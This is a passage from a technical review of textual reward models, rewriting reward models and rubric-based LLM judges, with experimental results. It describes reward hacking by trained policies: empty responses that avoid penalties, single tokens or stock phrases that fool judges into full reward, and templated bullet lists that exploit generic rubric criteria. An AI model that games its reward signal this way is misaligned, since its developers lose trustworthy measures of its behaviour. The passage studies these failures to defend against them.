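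This is the best evidence in the study that textual reward models can generalise better. It is stronger evidence for written reasoning than for the textual verdict, since the one-token judge scored below the *untrained* reasoning judge's 76.6% on the same questions. Training on a narrow data set seems to have taught the one-token judge shortcuts, much as it does with a scalar head. The reasoning judge also lost some ability, with its score on the rest of RewardBench falling from 78.0% to 75.0% after training.

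The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how it is trained to reason. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on its own successful reasoning, without using DPO to contrast this with failed reasoning, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.4%, no better than before training. They also tried taking the first round of reasoning from other language models. Over three rounds, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% when the first round came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and rose from 69.6% to 78.3% when it came from GPT-4. All of these judges started from the same network and produced the same form of output, so the 15-point difference in final RewardBench accuracy came from the training procedure alone.

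One of the paper's examples shows that a judge can explain its choice and still choose badly. A user asks for the names of two ocean animals. One answer gives two, and the other gives three in a longer sentence. The untrained judge writes a long analysis and chooses the longer answer because it is more detailed. The trained judge writes that the user asked for two and chooses the shorter answer.

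*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a textual reward model that writes principles for judging responses to a prompt, critiques the responses and then scores them. Its accuracy improved as the researchers used more computation to sample and combine critiques. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes scalar and textual reward models trained on the same human comparisons. The two kinds of model share training data, but they can still differ in training method and in how much computation each judgement takes.

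Mahan and colleagues explain how to train a policy against their judges, but they did not do so. The judge compares each new response with a fixed reference response and estimates the probability p that the new one is better. The reward is then log(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley-Terry model equals the difference between the two responses' scores. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2. If p comes from counting votes, a unanimous result gives an infinite reward, so an engineer would have to cap it. Mahan and colleagues leave reward hacking of such judges to later work.

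### Training a reward model to rewrite responses

Zhou and colleagues did train policies, with a reward model that neither scores responses nor explains its judgement. It learns to rewrite them. Given a rejected response, it learns to produce the chosen one, and given a chosen response, it learns to repeat it unchanged. The loss is the ordinary one for text generation:

loss = −log P(chosen | prompt, rejected) − log P(chosen | prompt, chosen)

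This method needs no labels beyond the usual comparisons. During policy training, the reward model reads the policy's response and writes its own version. Each token before the first disagreement between the two versions gets a reward of 1. From that point on, a token gets 0 if it matches what the reward model would have written next and −1 if it differs.

In the paper's example, the policy's answer begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need", while the reward model's version continues with "You don't" after the first sentence. If each word is one token, the four words of the first sentence get a reward of 1 each, and "If" gets −1. The reward model also predicts "you" after "If", and this word gets 0. It then predicts "don't", so "need" gets −1. The total reward is 2.

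The policy therefore receives only numbers, not text, as in ordinary RLHF, but it receives one for each token. To separate the effect of per-token rewards from that of the new reward model, the researchers also tried giving the policy only the sum of the token rewards for each response.

They trained Llama 2 policies with 7 billion parameters on safety comparisons. They measured usefulness with a separate helpfulness reward model and with MT-Bench, and had GPT-4 judge safety against the starting policy:

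| Policy | Helpfulness score | MT-Bench | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.65 | 5.81 | 50% |
| Scalar reward model | −12.23 | 5.23 | 60% |
| Rewriting model, one total per response | −8.22 | 5.49 | 64% |
| Rewriting model, one reward per token | −4.03 | 5.51 | 81% |

The scalar reward produced the stock refusals described at the start. The second and last rows differ by 8.2 helpfulness points. Changing the reward model but keeping one number per response accounted for 4.0 of those points, and giving rewards token by token accounted for the other 4.2. For a Gemma policy with 2 billion parameters, almost all of the improvement came from rewarding individual tokens. Its helpfulness score was −9.57 with the scalar reward, −9.16 with the new reward model's total for each response, and −4.14 with token rewards.

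The results differ on the other two measures. On MT-Bench, totals accounted for nearly all of the improvement for both policies. In GPT-4's comparisons across three tasks and two model sizes, policies trained with token rewards beat those trained with scalar rewards 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% for policies trained with totals. The helpfulness score comes from a learned scalar reward model, which can itself be wrong, so it shouldn't count for more than the other two measures. The paper's error margins don't help to resolve the disagreement, because most of those on the win rates equal p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single win or loss and not the uncertainty of the average.

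Totals were also enough to prevent padding. In a set of paired dialogue summaries, the preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of pairs. The scalar reward raised the average length of the 7-billion-parameter policy's summaries from 146.7 to 164.1, an increase of 17.4 (the paper's own table gives 27.3). The average was 144.2 with totals and 145.0 with token rewards. The reward formula does not favour brevity, since a long response that the reward model repeats in full receives a higher reward than a short one.

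These experiments don't show that the textual form caused the improvement. The rewriting model learned to generate chosen responses, but the scalar model had no text-generation loss like the one Yang, Ding and colleagues added. A fair comparison would train the scalar model with that loss and spread its score over the tokens, as in earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite but did not test against.

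Their test on unfamiliar prompts is limited as well. They trained both reward models on Reddit summaries and then trained policies on news articles. Token rewards beat the scalar reward 71.9% of the time for the smaller policy and 68.3% for the larger. On Reddit posts, the figures were 67.9% and 72.1%. The rewriting model's advantage was therefore larger on news articles for one policy and on Reddit posts for the other, so these results are not evidence that it handles unfamiliar text especially well. It seems to be a better reward model on both kinds of prompt.

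When the researchers removed the positive token rewards and kept only the penalties, the policies learned to give empty responses, which can't contain a wrong token. Gemma did this 68.5% of the time and Llama 86% of the time. Restoring the positive rewards solved the problem in this case. But a policy can exploit a reward built from text, just as it can exploit a scalar score.

### Textual judges under optimisation

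Some textual judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models asked to check answers against a reference solution often marked a response as correct when it consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. This is an obvious case of misranking, and a policy that finds such a phrase can earn full reward without answering the question. Training the judges on empty openings labelled as wrong made them much more robust. This fix improves the coverage of the training data but does not change the form of the judgement.

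A subtler failure occurs when the judge follows a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics should make the reward depend less on vague or arbitrary preferences, because every point has a stated reason.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such a reward remains during long training. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. They didn't use the stronger judge for training because it cost 20 times as much.

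For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. These curves have the same shape as those in Gao and colleagues' experiments with scalar reward models.

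A difference in leniency between the judges could explain a gap between their scores, but if that difference is constant, it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also examined the answers. Later in training, the answers had become more alike and relied on templates. Rubrics often contain generic criteria, such as whether an answer is well organised, and a policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy list of bullet points.

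The training judge often made mistakes. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, it marked about 40% of all medical criteria and 37% of all scientific criteria as met by the 8-billion-parameter policy when the stronger judge marked them as unmet. Both judges used the same criteria, so these disagreements come from how they applied the rubric. Gaps in the rubric could do further harm that neither judge would detect.

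The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, while keeping at least three. The same selection applies to all the answers to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. Over many steps, each criterion still influences the policy, but no single criterion is rewarded every time. If several criteria are nearly identical, dropping them separately has little effect. With three copies and a dropout rate of 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant of the method therefore groups similar criteria and drops them as a block.

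Randomly leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score for the 8-billion-parameter policy from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The policy's best score during training hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Random selection doesn't correct the training judge's errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that it makes them harder to exploit, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

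The experiment has no scalar reward model, so we can't tell from it whether rubrics and textual judges resist overoptimisation better or worse than a scalar head does. It does show that overoptimisation can happen with a training judge that has no scalar head and was not fitted to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Like an ordinary reward model, this judge makes mistakes, and the policy gets a numerical reward for finding them.
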